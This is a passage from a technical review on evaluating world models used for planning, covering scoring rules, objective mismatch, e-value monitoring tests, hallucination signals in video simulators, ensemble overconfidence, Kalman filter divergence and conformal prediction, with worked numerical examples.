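If the heating controller predicts exactly 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 19, the penalty is 1 degree. If it gives equal chances to 19 and 21, the penalty for the same reading is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Expressing uncertainty lowers the penalty here, but if the reading had been 20, the exact forecast would have had the lower penalty.

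Different proper rules can rank two imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. For example, if accidents happen on 1 in 100 trips, a model that predicts a chance of 1 in 1,000 gets a better Brier score than one that predicts 3 in 100, because 0.001 is closer to 0.01 than 0.03 is. The second model gets the better logarithmic score, because that rule heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that happens. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the choice of rule should depend on the application. For a robot that could hurt someone, the logarithmic score seems the better of the two.

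### Errors that build up over several steps

A one-step test gives the model the true present state and scores its prediction of the next. In a rollout, the model continues from its own predictions, so its errors feed into later ones. The effect depends on the system. If an error grows by 10% at each step, as it might for a robot balancing a pole, an error of 0.01 becomes about 1.2 after 50 steps. The same error almost disappears if it shrinks by 10% at each step, as it might for a house that drifts back towards the outdoor temperature. Two models with the same one-step error can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for long plans.

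A planner that looks 25 steps ahead needs a model that predicts well that far ahead, for the kinds of action sequence the planner will consider. Testing this takes more data than testing single steps, since a recording of 1,000 steps contains only 40 non-overlapping stretches of 25. Zidan and colleagues add that errors build up faster when a model's internal representation leaves out information that matters for the decision.

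### Errors that change decisions

Even an accurate long-range forecast can lead to a bad plan if its few errors affect the choice of actions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between what developers train a model for, usually likelihood, and what they use it for. In one experiment, they started with a model of a cart balancing a pole that a planner had used to earn a reward of 176. They then searched for changes to only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood of the test data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly.

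Such a damaging change is unlikely to happen by chance, but model exploitation can lead a planner to the same kind of error. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may also act in ways that never expose a bad model's errors. The central bank that never tries the peg is an example.

Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight in training to situations near the best path. This helped the cart's planner when data were scarce, but the method requires knowing roughly what the best path is.

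#### Value equivalence

Another response is to require accuracy only where it affects the value of a plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, which planners use to calculate how good a state is. For a policy π and a function *v* that gives each state a value, it is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

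Here *A* is the action that π chooses in state *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, *S′* is the next state, and γ is a discount on future value. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every pair of a policy and a function from those sets.

Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the rooms are worth 10 and 0. A model that always predicts a third room, worth 5, is value equivalent with these values because it gives the correct expected value, although it is wrong about the room every time. If the goal changes so that the first two rooms are both worth 10 and the third is worth nothing, the same model predicts 0 when the true value is 10. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as models are required to be equivalent for more policies and value functions. With enough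 of both, only the true model is left, provided the model class contains it. In an environment with ten states, four actions and known rewards, four suitably different policies and ten independent value functions are enough.

They also proved that fitting by maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the class contains one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that a learner that ignores how an agent will use its model may use its capacity on irrelevant parts of the environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that the value equivalence principle explains part of the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans without reconstructing its observations. But Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, showed that the MuZero loss and related losses, as researchers normally use them,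 don't always recover the correct model or the correct values. They proposed corrections, and found that models that represent randomness still have an advantage.

#### Recent tests on simulators

Researchers have found objective mismatch in simulators that predict internal codes. Cheung and He continued training a released simulator for five passes through its data and tested it on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The first pass reduced one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four passes reduced the error by a further 11%, but success barely changed. Across the fifteen checkpoints they saved from the end of the first pass onward, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

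Even in areas with little training data, where success started at 80%, it did not improve after the first pass, so the task wasn't simply too easy to show further progress. In another task, error fell by 93% with no detectable change in success. However, the tests could not detect differences smaller than about four to seven percentage points, so they don't rule out small benefits.

Selecting a model by its prediction loss can even make it worse for planning, as *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports from its own training runs. Results are similar for models that produce video. In *World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark that lets agents act on a simulator's predictions, good visual quality did not guarantee that agents succeeded, and how well the simulator followed their actions mattered more. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that using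 image-quality scores as the main measure of a world model repeats the mismatch between prediction scores and usefulness for planning.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, explain part of this result. A planner only compares candidate plans, so an error that raises all their predicted costs equally doesn't change its choice. If three plans have true costs of 5, 6 and 9, a planner using predictions of 8, 9 and 12 still picks the best plan, although the mean squared error is 9. With predictions of 6.2, 5.8 and 9, the error is only 0.49, but the planner wrongly picks the second plan.

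Lu and colleagues therefore measure the error that remains after the best possible shift and rescaling of the predicted costs. If ĉ_k is the predicted cost of plan *k* and c_k its true cost, this decision-relevant residual is

DRR = min over a > 0 and b of max_k | a·ĉ_k + b − c_k |

They proved that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice this residual. The residual is zero for the first model in the example and at least 0.5 for the second.

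The experiment used fixed sets of 128 candidate plans and ran every plan in the simulator that defined the task, so that all models faced the same choices. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method. In two of them, one on PushT and one on a cube-moving task, the error fell by the same 23%. On PushT, training closed 57% of the gap between the plans the model originally picked and those it would have picked using the true outcomes, compared with 8% on the cube task. Over all 18 combinations, improvement in choices was more closely correlated with the reduction in DRR (rank correlation 0.82) than with the reduction in squared error (0.61).

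Min and colleagues found something similar by correcting parts of the error separately. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, most of the squared error was common to all candidate plans. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between plans improved the choices more than correcting the common part, even though it left more squared error. In other settings, correcting the common part helped more. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) proposes scoring multi-step error only on the parts of the state that affect the decision. A model's rank can then change with the task, even though its total error stays the same.

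A more direct test is to predict how well policies will do and then run them. *ProWorld* (2026) used a simulator to predict success rates for 12 pairs of robot policy and task, and compared them with results on real robots. The correlation was 0.95, against 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival simulators. But the line of best fit was

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

in percentage points, so a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time gets a prediction of about 27%. The simulator is good at ranking policies but too optimistic about weak ones. Before the developers added data on failures, the corresponding prediction was about 34%.

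### Predictive checks

The comparisons so far show which of two models is better, but both may be bad. A posterior predictive check tests whether a model could plausibly have produced the data. It draws parameters from the model's posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. It then compares the real value of a chosen statistic, such as the number of successes or the longest run of failures, with the simulated values.

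The learner from the first section considers only coins with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. After 70 heads in 100 flips, it is nearly certain that the chance is close to 0.6. But fewer than 3 in 100 data sets simulated from its posterior would contain 70 heads or more. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, practically no simulated data set would contain that many. The check can therefore detect that every coin in the class fits the data poorly, which the posterior doesn't show because it only compares those coins with each other.

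Whether the check detects an error depends heavily on the choice of statistic. For the monopolist, total revenue would show nothing wrong, but average sales at the high price would reveal the error. A model will also pass almost automatically on a statistic it was fitted to match. The overconfident agent adjusts its estimate of the return until predicted output equals real output, so comparing the two on the same data doesn't test its model, but comparing them on new data from a different level of effort would.

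### Tests that can be read at any time

An operator monitoring an agent wants to stop it as soon as the evidence against its model is strong enough. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. If a tester checks it after every task and stops the first time it falls below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is well above 5% and approaches 100% as the checking continues. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) links the recent reproducibility crisis in science partly to this practice.

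They recommend e-values instead. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the money a gambler has after betting one pound against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large profit is evidence against it.

The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains. If p₀ is the model under test and p₁ an alternative chosen before the outcome *y*, it is

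e = p₁(y) / p₀(y)

The tester multiplies the e-values from successive outcomes. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the model is right, the probability that this product *ever* exceeds 1/α is at most α. He called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). For example, the odds of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets are no better than even, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts it. The tester can therefore check the product after every task and stop as soon as it exceeds 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

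Suppose an agent claims that it succeeds at 90% of its tasks but succeeds at only 70%, and the tester bets on 70%. Each success multiplies the evidence by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the claim were true, the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, as the definition requires. At the agent's real success rate, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of about 0.154 per task, so it takes about 20 tasks on average to reach the required ln 20, or about 3.0. For example, the evidence would be 21.6 after 14 successes and 6 failures, but only about 0.1 after 18 successes and 2 failures.

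The test is valid whatever alternative the tester picks, but a bad choice makes it weak. If the agent succeeds 85% of the time, a bet on 70% tends to lose money over many tasks, because the logarithm of the evidence falls by about 0.05 per task on average. The test will probably never detect that the claim is false. The tester can split the stake between several alternatives, and the test stays valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value. With half the stake on 70% and half on 85%, the test takes about 24 tasks to detect the false claim if the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and about 300 if it succeeds 85% of the time.

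A long period of good performance also makes a later decline slower to detect. If the agent succeeds on 90 of its first 100 tasks, the evidence from a bet on 70% falls to about 0.00001. If its success rate then drops to 70%, the evidence takes about 95 more tasks to pass the threshold of 20, instead of about 20 tasks. The tester can avoid this delay by resetting the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The 5% guarantee no longer holds with these resets, so the tester instead chooses a threshold that makes false alarms rare enough over time.

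E-values suit agents partly because they remain valid even though an agent's next task may depend on what happened in the last one. The calculation only needs the expected multiplier to be at most one given everything that has happened so far. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses this property to test whether an agent's decisions are correct during deployment, when the number of decisions is not fixed in advance. A large e-value shows only that the stated probabilities are wrong. Finding out why still requires checking the predictions separately by situation and action.

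### Warning signals inside a video simulator

The tests above require known outcomes, but an agent planning inside a simulator would benefit from a warning before it acts. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for signals inside a simulator that indicate where its predictions will fail. They use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what would happen in reality.

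They built a data set of 65,600 recordings, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, mazes and Atari games. The data set includes the true action and reward at every step, and every task has a simulator in which they could check predictions. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing. The model follows the design of Dreamer 4, an earlier world model. An encoder compresses each frame into a code, a dynamics network predicts the next code from past codes and actions, and a decoder turns codes back into images.

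Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the present frame. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action, so the model works like a video generator.
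- In scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during a rollout, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

One test for ignored actions shuffles the actions among the examples in a batch, so that most frames come with the wrong action, and measures how much the one-step prediction error rises. The model counts as ignoring actions if the error with shuffled actions is less than 1.1 times the error with the true ones. An ordinary accuracy score could miss this problem, because in many videos the next frame looks much the same whatever the agent does.

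#### The three signals

All three signals come from the trained model itself and need neither labels nor further training. The round-trip residual takes a predicted code ẑ, decodes it into an image, encodes the image again and measures the change:

u_r = ‖ ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ)) ‖

A predicted scene unlike anything the encoder and decoder have learned tends to come back altered.

The other two use the way the dynamics network makes a prediction. It starts from random noise and refines it into a code over several small steps. At each step *k* it has an estimate x̂_k of the final code, and flow instability is the average movement of that estimate over the second half of the steps:

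u_f = average over late steps of ‖ x̂_(k+1) − x̂_k ‖

If the context and action determine the next frame clearly, the estimate settles quickly. Inter-seed variance repeats the whole process from *N* different samples of noise, with the same past and action, and measures how much the results differ:

u_s = variance of ẑ₁, …, ẑ_N

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals even when the model is right. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by *m*, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next.

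They tested the signals on about 9,000 new sequences of 24 frames. They measured each rollout's quality by how much more accurate it was than repeating the last frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this measure, so higher signals went with worse rollouts. They also checked whether the signals could identify tasks where the model ignored actions or where its rollouts were no better than repeating the last frame. The table gives the probability that a task with the given problem has a higher signal than a task without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

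| Signal | Actions ignored | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, u_r / m | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, u_f / m | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, u_s / m | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion in the scene, m | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Flow instability without dividing by m | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals are clearly better than motion alone at detecting ignored actions. They add very little for diverging scenes, where the round-trip residual does slightly worse than motion. The number of training frames is almost useless as a predictor, even though Hansen and Wang attribute hallucination mainly to poor coverage. A task can have many frames and still be poorly covered if they all show much the same thing.

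#### Rebalanced sampling and new data

The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the training frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang then trained the model further, sampling every task equally often instead of every frame. On new recordings from the 200 tasks, rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels, which corresponds to about 18% lower squared pixel error. Shuffling the actions also worsened predictions more than before, so the predictions depended more on the actions, and all three warning signals fell. The comparison is with the model before this extra training, so part of the gain may come from training for longer. Cheung and He also shifted a different model's training towards rare situations and found no detectable gain in planning.

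On the ten unfamiliar tasks, the model reconstructed images badly, and its round-trip residual was more than three times as high as on familiar ones. Hansen and Wang collected 50 recordings per task in several ways and retrained the model on each set. One method, which they call curiosity, collected data where a high residual indicated that the model was likely to fail. The agent imagined several courses of action, picked the one with the highest residual and carried it out in the real task. Hansen and Wang then ran a planner with each retrained model and scaled the scores from 0 to 1.

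| Source of the 50 recordings per task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None (model after rebalanced sampling) | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources together | 0.390 |

Acting at random without any model scored 0.118. Curiosity-driven exploration reached about 90% of the score from expert or human data. The planner did worse after retraining on random actions than with no new data at all, although the rollouts became far more accurate, nearly matching those from expert data. This is another sign that average accuracy is a poor guide to planning performance. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between them mean little. All the tasks were simulated, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for much larger models or for real robots with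 noisy sensors.

### Surprise and faulty sensors

An agent can also get a warning by comparing its prediction with a new observation. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use Bayesian surprise, which is the KL divergence between the model's belief after seeing an observation and its belief before:

surprise = KL( q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) )

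Here h_t is the model's summary of the past, x_t is the new observation and z_t is the state it infers. In their tests, surprise grew with the amount of noise added to the sensors. Engineers have long applied a related test to the errors of tracking filters.

Zollicoffer and colleagues' method for agents with several sensors looks for the subset of sensors with the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. They train the model with sensors missing at random, so that a missing sensor does not look like a fault. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, delays and other faults. The agent identified failed sensors and kept more of its reward than agents without this method.

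When an agent has only one sensor and can't switch to another, the method first tries to reconstruct the observation. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the method tries to remove the noise and checks again. If the error is still too high, the agent rejects the observation and continues from its own predictions until it receives one it can accept. This approach gave the best scores in a four-lane driving task under all the kinds of noise tested. When applied to Cosmos, a large video model, it raised the average quality of videos generated from corrupted input from 0.755 to 0.810.

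The method assumes that surprise comes from a faulty sensor, but a wrong model can also cause it. If a road floods and the model was trained only on dry roads, the camera will produce the most surprising readings. An agent that ignores the camera will keep its wrong belief and discard the evidence against it. Zollicoffer and colleagues didn't test this case, because their experiments corrupted the sensors and always left at least one clean. A second sensor can help distinguish a faulty sensor from a wrong model. If a radar also detects something unusual on the road, the camera is less likely to be broken. An agent with only one sensor can't make this check, and its predictions drift further from reality the longer it relies on them.

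### Errors that every version shares

Low surprise isn't evidence that a model is right about actions the agent hasn't tried. The overconfident agent sees exactly the output it expects, and the central bank sees no attacks and expects none. Signals based on disagreement have a similar limit. Inter-seed variance compares predictions from one set of weights, so the predictions can all share a systematic error in those weights. Five heating models might predict temperatures between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees for a long boiler run that would really reach 23, a spread of only 0.2 degrees despite an error of about 3.

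Training several copies of a model separately helps only with the errors they don't share. Lu and colleagues tested copies that started from the same released model and continued training on the same data by the same method, but with different random seeds. These copies made largely the same errors about the best plans, with only 0% to 28% of the error independent. Choosing plans by the consensus of three copies still raised success on PushT from 89.6% to 92.0%. Copies trained by different methods shared somewhat less of their error.

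Models with quite different designs can also share a fault. In Min and colleagues' cube task, five families of model all judged a plan by the distance between its final code and the goal's code. In every family, this distance was almost unrelated to how close the cube came to its target, even when the final code came from the real final image. Min and colleagues found the fault by carrying out the plans and measuring where the cube ended up.

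## Measuring and correcting overconfidence

A model is overconfident when its errors are larger than its stated uncertainty implies. More experience can make this worse, because many learners lower their stated uncertainty with every observation, even when their model is wrong and its errors are growing.

### A filter that becomes surer as its error grows

Suppose a filter estimates the water level in a tank from a sensor whose noise has a variance of 1. The filter assumes that the level is constant, so it reports the average of all the readings so far, which would be the best estimate if the assumption were true. But the level rises by 0.1 at each step. After 100 steps it has risen by 10, while the average reading is only about 5 above the starting level, so the estimate is about 5 too low. The filter still reports a standard deviation of 0.1, because the average of 100 independent readings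 of a constant level would have a variance of 1/100.

A Kalman filter, the standard tool for such problems, calculates its variance from its assumptions and the number of readings, without using the size of its errors. The variance then determines the gain, which is the fraction of each prediction error that the filter adds to its estimate. After 100 readings the gain is about 0.01. The next reading is about 5 above the prediction but moves the estimate by only 0.05, while the level rises by another 0.1. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a survey of how forecasters combine models with measurements, calls this failure "filter divergence" and lists neglected model error among its causes.

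Engineers test for it by dividing each squared prediction error by the variance the filter predicted for it:

(reading − prediction)² / predicted variance

The predicted variance includes the sensor noise, so it is 1.01 after 100 readings. With a correct model, the ratio averages 1. For the tank, it grows as follows.

| Readings | Error of the estimate | Reported standard deviation | Average ratio |
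|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 1.45 | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.10 | 26 |
| 300 | 14.95 | 0.06 | 227 |

The test needs only the readings, so an operator can run it without knowing the true level. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) counts a filter as overconfident if the average ratio is higher than chance would explain. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) notes that a high ratio can also mean the estimates are biased, as they are here.

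One fix is to add process noise to the model, which represents random changes in the level. If the filter adds a variance of 0.5 before each reading, the variance of its estimate just before a reading settles at 1, the same as the sensor's noise variance, and the gain stays at one half. Each reading then halves the gap, and the level rises by 0.1 between readings, so the estimate lags by only 0.1 after each reading. The ratio averages about 0.7, which makes the filter slightly underconfident. The drawback is that the estimate now follows the sensor's noise, so it would keep fluctuating around the level with a standard deviation of about 0.58 even if the level stopped rising.

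The new model is still false, because the level rises steadily, not at random. A filter that also estimated the rate of change could eliminate the lag. Increasing the assumed noise doesn't always correct overconfidence. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a filter tracked a simulated drone in two dimensions and assumed a fixed height and a constant velocity. It remained overconfident whatever measurement noise it assumed, because its model could not represent the drone's motion.

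### Bayesian intervals under misspecification

The tank is an extreme case of a general problem. In 2012, Kleijn and van der Vaart worked out what a Bayesian learner's uncertainty looks like when its model class excludes the truth. Under certain conditions, the posterior approaches a bell curve as the data grow. For a single parameter and *n* observations, its variance is about

1 / (nV)

where *V* measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at its peak. But if one repeated the whole experiment with new data, the estimate would vary with a variance of about

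D / (nV²)

where *D* is the variance, from one observation to the next, of the log-likelihood's slope. When the model is correct, *D* equals *V* and the two formulas agree. Otherwise they generally differ, so *Variational bagging* (2025) warns that Bayesian intervals can't be expected to contain the best-fitting parameter as often as they should. According to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023), the intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true process.

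Suppose a learner estimates a constant level and assumes a noise variance of 1, when the true variance is 4. Then *V* is 1 and *D* is 4, so the learner reports half the correct standard deviation. Its 95% intervals contain the true level only about 67% of the time, however much data it collects. If the true variance were 0.25, the same intervals would contain the level more than 99.9% of the time.

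Correcting the width solves only part of the problem, because the interval is centred on the best-fitting model, which may itself be wrong.

### Giving the data less weight

A learner can also slow down its own growth in certainty by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 makes the learner ignore the data. In the example with a noise variance of 4, η = 0.25 makes every four readings count as one, which gives the interval the right width.

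Grünwald and van Ommen showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017) that this can also improve predictions. They generated data in which about half the points lay exactly at (0, 0). The rest had *x* spread evenly between −1 and 1 and *y* scattered around zero. The candidate curves were polynomials of degree up to 50, including the correct one, a flat line, but the model assumed that the noise was the same everywhere. Given 100 points, standard Bayes fitted complicated curves and predicted badly. When they left out the points at (0, 0), which made the noise constant, standard Bayes did well.

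This is compatible with Berk's result that belief narrows to the best-fitting model, because that result and its extensions need conditions that can fail when there are very many models. Here a mixture of bad curves scores better on the logarithmic rule than the best single curve, so Bayes' rule favours the mixture, although its average prediction is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries several values of η. For each value, it predicts every point from the points before it and scores the individual models in the posterior, because mixing them can hide their errors. It chose a value of about 0.4 and predicted well.

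Choosing η is hard. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose it by Bayesian methods instead, the correction was far too weak. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) found that lowering η improved predictions only up to a point, after which the posterior included too many poor models. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proved that, once there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate, the choice of η hardly affects predictions, because changing η doesn't change which model fits best.

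For the tank, η = 0.4 would leave the estimate off by 5 and raise the reported standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.16. Process noise works much better because it gives old readings less weight than new ones. With a gain of one half, the latest reading gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

### Ensembles

Developers of neural world models usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the predictions of an ensemble of models disagree. Planners can then avoid actions whose outcomes the models disagree about. The method assumes that the models agree where they have enough data and disagree elsewhere, so it misses errors they all share. Even when the models disagree where their predictions are wrong, the disagreement may be far too small relative to the errors.

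Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a five-member ensemble that simulates a four-legged robot. Over 100-step rollouts, disagreement between the members had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it was a good guide to which predictions were worst. But only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than one stated standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if they followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation. To reach 68%, the stated standard deviations would have had to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 31 times as large after 100.

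Part of the reason is that each of the five members shares about 89% of its parameters with the others. The software also gives every member the average of all five predictions as its next input, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. An ensemble of five separately trained models reached 60%, though on only four test trajectories.

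Each member also predicts a variance for its own output, but the training method makes this useless. It draws a random value from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true value *y*. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²

This is lowest at σ = 0, so the model does best by reporting zero uncertainty, however noisy the data are. The logarithmic score would not have this fault.

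Disagreement can even fall during a rollout while the error rises. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied simulators of the type used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience. In 50-step rollouts on four simulated control tasks, disagreement started high when the starting state was unfamiliar but soon fell to the level for familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The rollouts seemed to drift towards situations that were common in the training data, where the ensemble agreed. These situations often had high rewards, so the simulator also predicted too much reward.

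A change in the environment can also make predictors less accurate without making them disagree more. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors for the PushT block-pushing task and made the floor slippery partway through. The one-step error in the block's position became 2.79 times as large, while disagreement between the predictors fell by 23%. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any change to the physics did.

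To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames in the predictors' input with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. One-step error changed by only a few percent, so the predictors were ignoring the block's motion, which is what a change in friction affects. Friction had been constant in their training data, so training had never required them to use motion. A more varied ensemble probably wouldn't help if all its members ignored the same evidence. The three predictors had much less training than the model they were based on, but that model ignored motion too. The gap between predictions and real observations did give a warning, roughly doubling on the slippery floor.

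### Recalibration and conformal prediction

Recalibration corrects stated probabilities using a record of outcomes. If an agent has given itself a 90% chance on each of a hundred tasks and succeeded on 70, an operator can treat its next 90% as 70%. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a smooth curve that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies. All such methods assume that the relation between stated probabilities and outcomes will stay the same. They also can't distinguish between tasks to which the agent gives the same probability, so if this agent gives every task 90%, the corrected forecast will be 70% for easy and hard tasks alike.

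Conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around a forecast. Suppose the heating controller has recorded its errors on 99 mornings that were not used to fit its model. It sorts them by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 0.5 degrees, so from then on it predicts its best estimate plus or minus 0.5. If the next morning is exchangeable with the others, meaning that the order of the hundred mornings carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling within the interval. In general, for *n* past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the half-width is the error with rank

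⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument works even if the model is badly wrong, but a bad model will have wide intervals.

The guarantee is an average over all mornings. If one morning in ten is frosty, the controller could miss every frosty morning, when heating matters most, and still achieve 90%.

Singh applied a similar correction to the robot ensemble, with a separate multiplier for each number of steps ahead. Singh fitted the multipliers on nine recorded episodes and tested them on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation was within ten percentage points of the 68% target at every horizon. At two standard deviations, coverage 100 steps ahead was 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Results were less consistent for Singh's own models on episodes they had not seen in training. Their overall coverage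 at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 separate checks met the target.

### What happens when the policy changes

An agent that changes its policy breaks the assumption behind these corrections. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. Suppose the heating controller's 99 mornings all involved boiler runs of one or two hours, and it now plans a five-hour run. If its straight-line model is off by 3 degrees for runs that long, the interval of plus or minus 0.5 degrees will miss almost every time.

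Recalibrating after each change creates a loop, because the new interval changes what the agent does and so changes the errors it observes. This is especially difficult around people or other agents that react to the agent. One approach is to widen the interval in advance to cover the next policy. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), the planner adds a margin equal to the size of the policy change multiplied by a constant β, which bounds how much the prediction error can grow per unit of policy change. If β is 2 metres per unit, a policy change of 0.1 adds 0.2 metres. The guarantee holds only if β is a valid bound, and if β is large, the agent can change its policy only slowly.

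*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead repeats the cycle of acting, recalibrating and replanning until the errors stop changing. It gives conditions under which the cycle converges to a single stable state. But *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such convergence results don't guarantee coverage after each update before the cycle converges. In the stable state, as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent also learns nothing about actions it has stopped taking.

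Another method gives more weight to past cases that the new policy makes more likely. A case counts double if its action is twice as common under the new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate when there are many variables, which has limited their use. The weights also can't make up for missing data. If the controller has never run the boiler for five hours, there are no errors from such runs to weight. Other methods widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after a success. They can control the long-run share of misses, but they react only after the agent has made a mistake.

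### Training world models to state their confidence

Developers can also train a model to predict its own errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) added a small network to a video simulator of a robot arm. For each small part of a predicted frame, the network estimates the probability that the error will be below a given threshold. It is trained with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Maps of these estimates marked doubtful areas, such as a carrot that appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper. An earlier paper, *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025), gave a single confidence value for a whole video and separated epistemic uncertainty from randomness.

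Mei and colleagues reported low calibration error on test videos like those used in training. Higher confidence went with lower error, but only moderately, with correlations of −0.37 for a version with one fixed threshold and −0.17 for one that accepts any threshold. They also collected 50 recordings with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper appearance, and the maps highlighted many of the errors. These tests mostly changed how the scene looked, and objects attached to the gripper were too light to noticeably affect its movement, so the tests don't show whether the model would detect a change like Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee covers only data like those used in training.

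When a world model predicts in text, its confidence can be measured with little compute from the probability it assigned to its own words. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system that averages the log-probabilities of the words or word fragments in a prediction and converts the average back to a number between 0 and 1. If that number is below a threshold, the system withholds the prediction from the agent, because wrong predictions had led an agent to choose worse actions than it did without any predictions.

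An average of this kind can hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. Suppose a model predicts 21 words, assigning a probability of 99% to each of 20 words but only 10% to the word "open", which describes a door. The confidence score is still about 0.89.

### Agents that predict their own success

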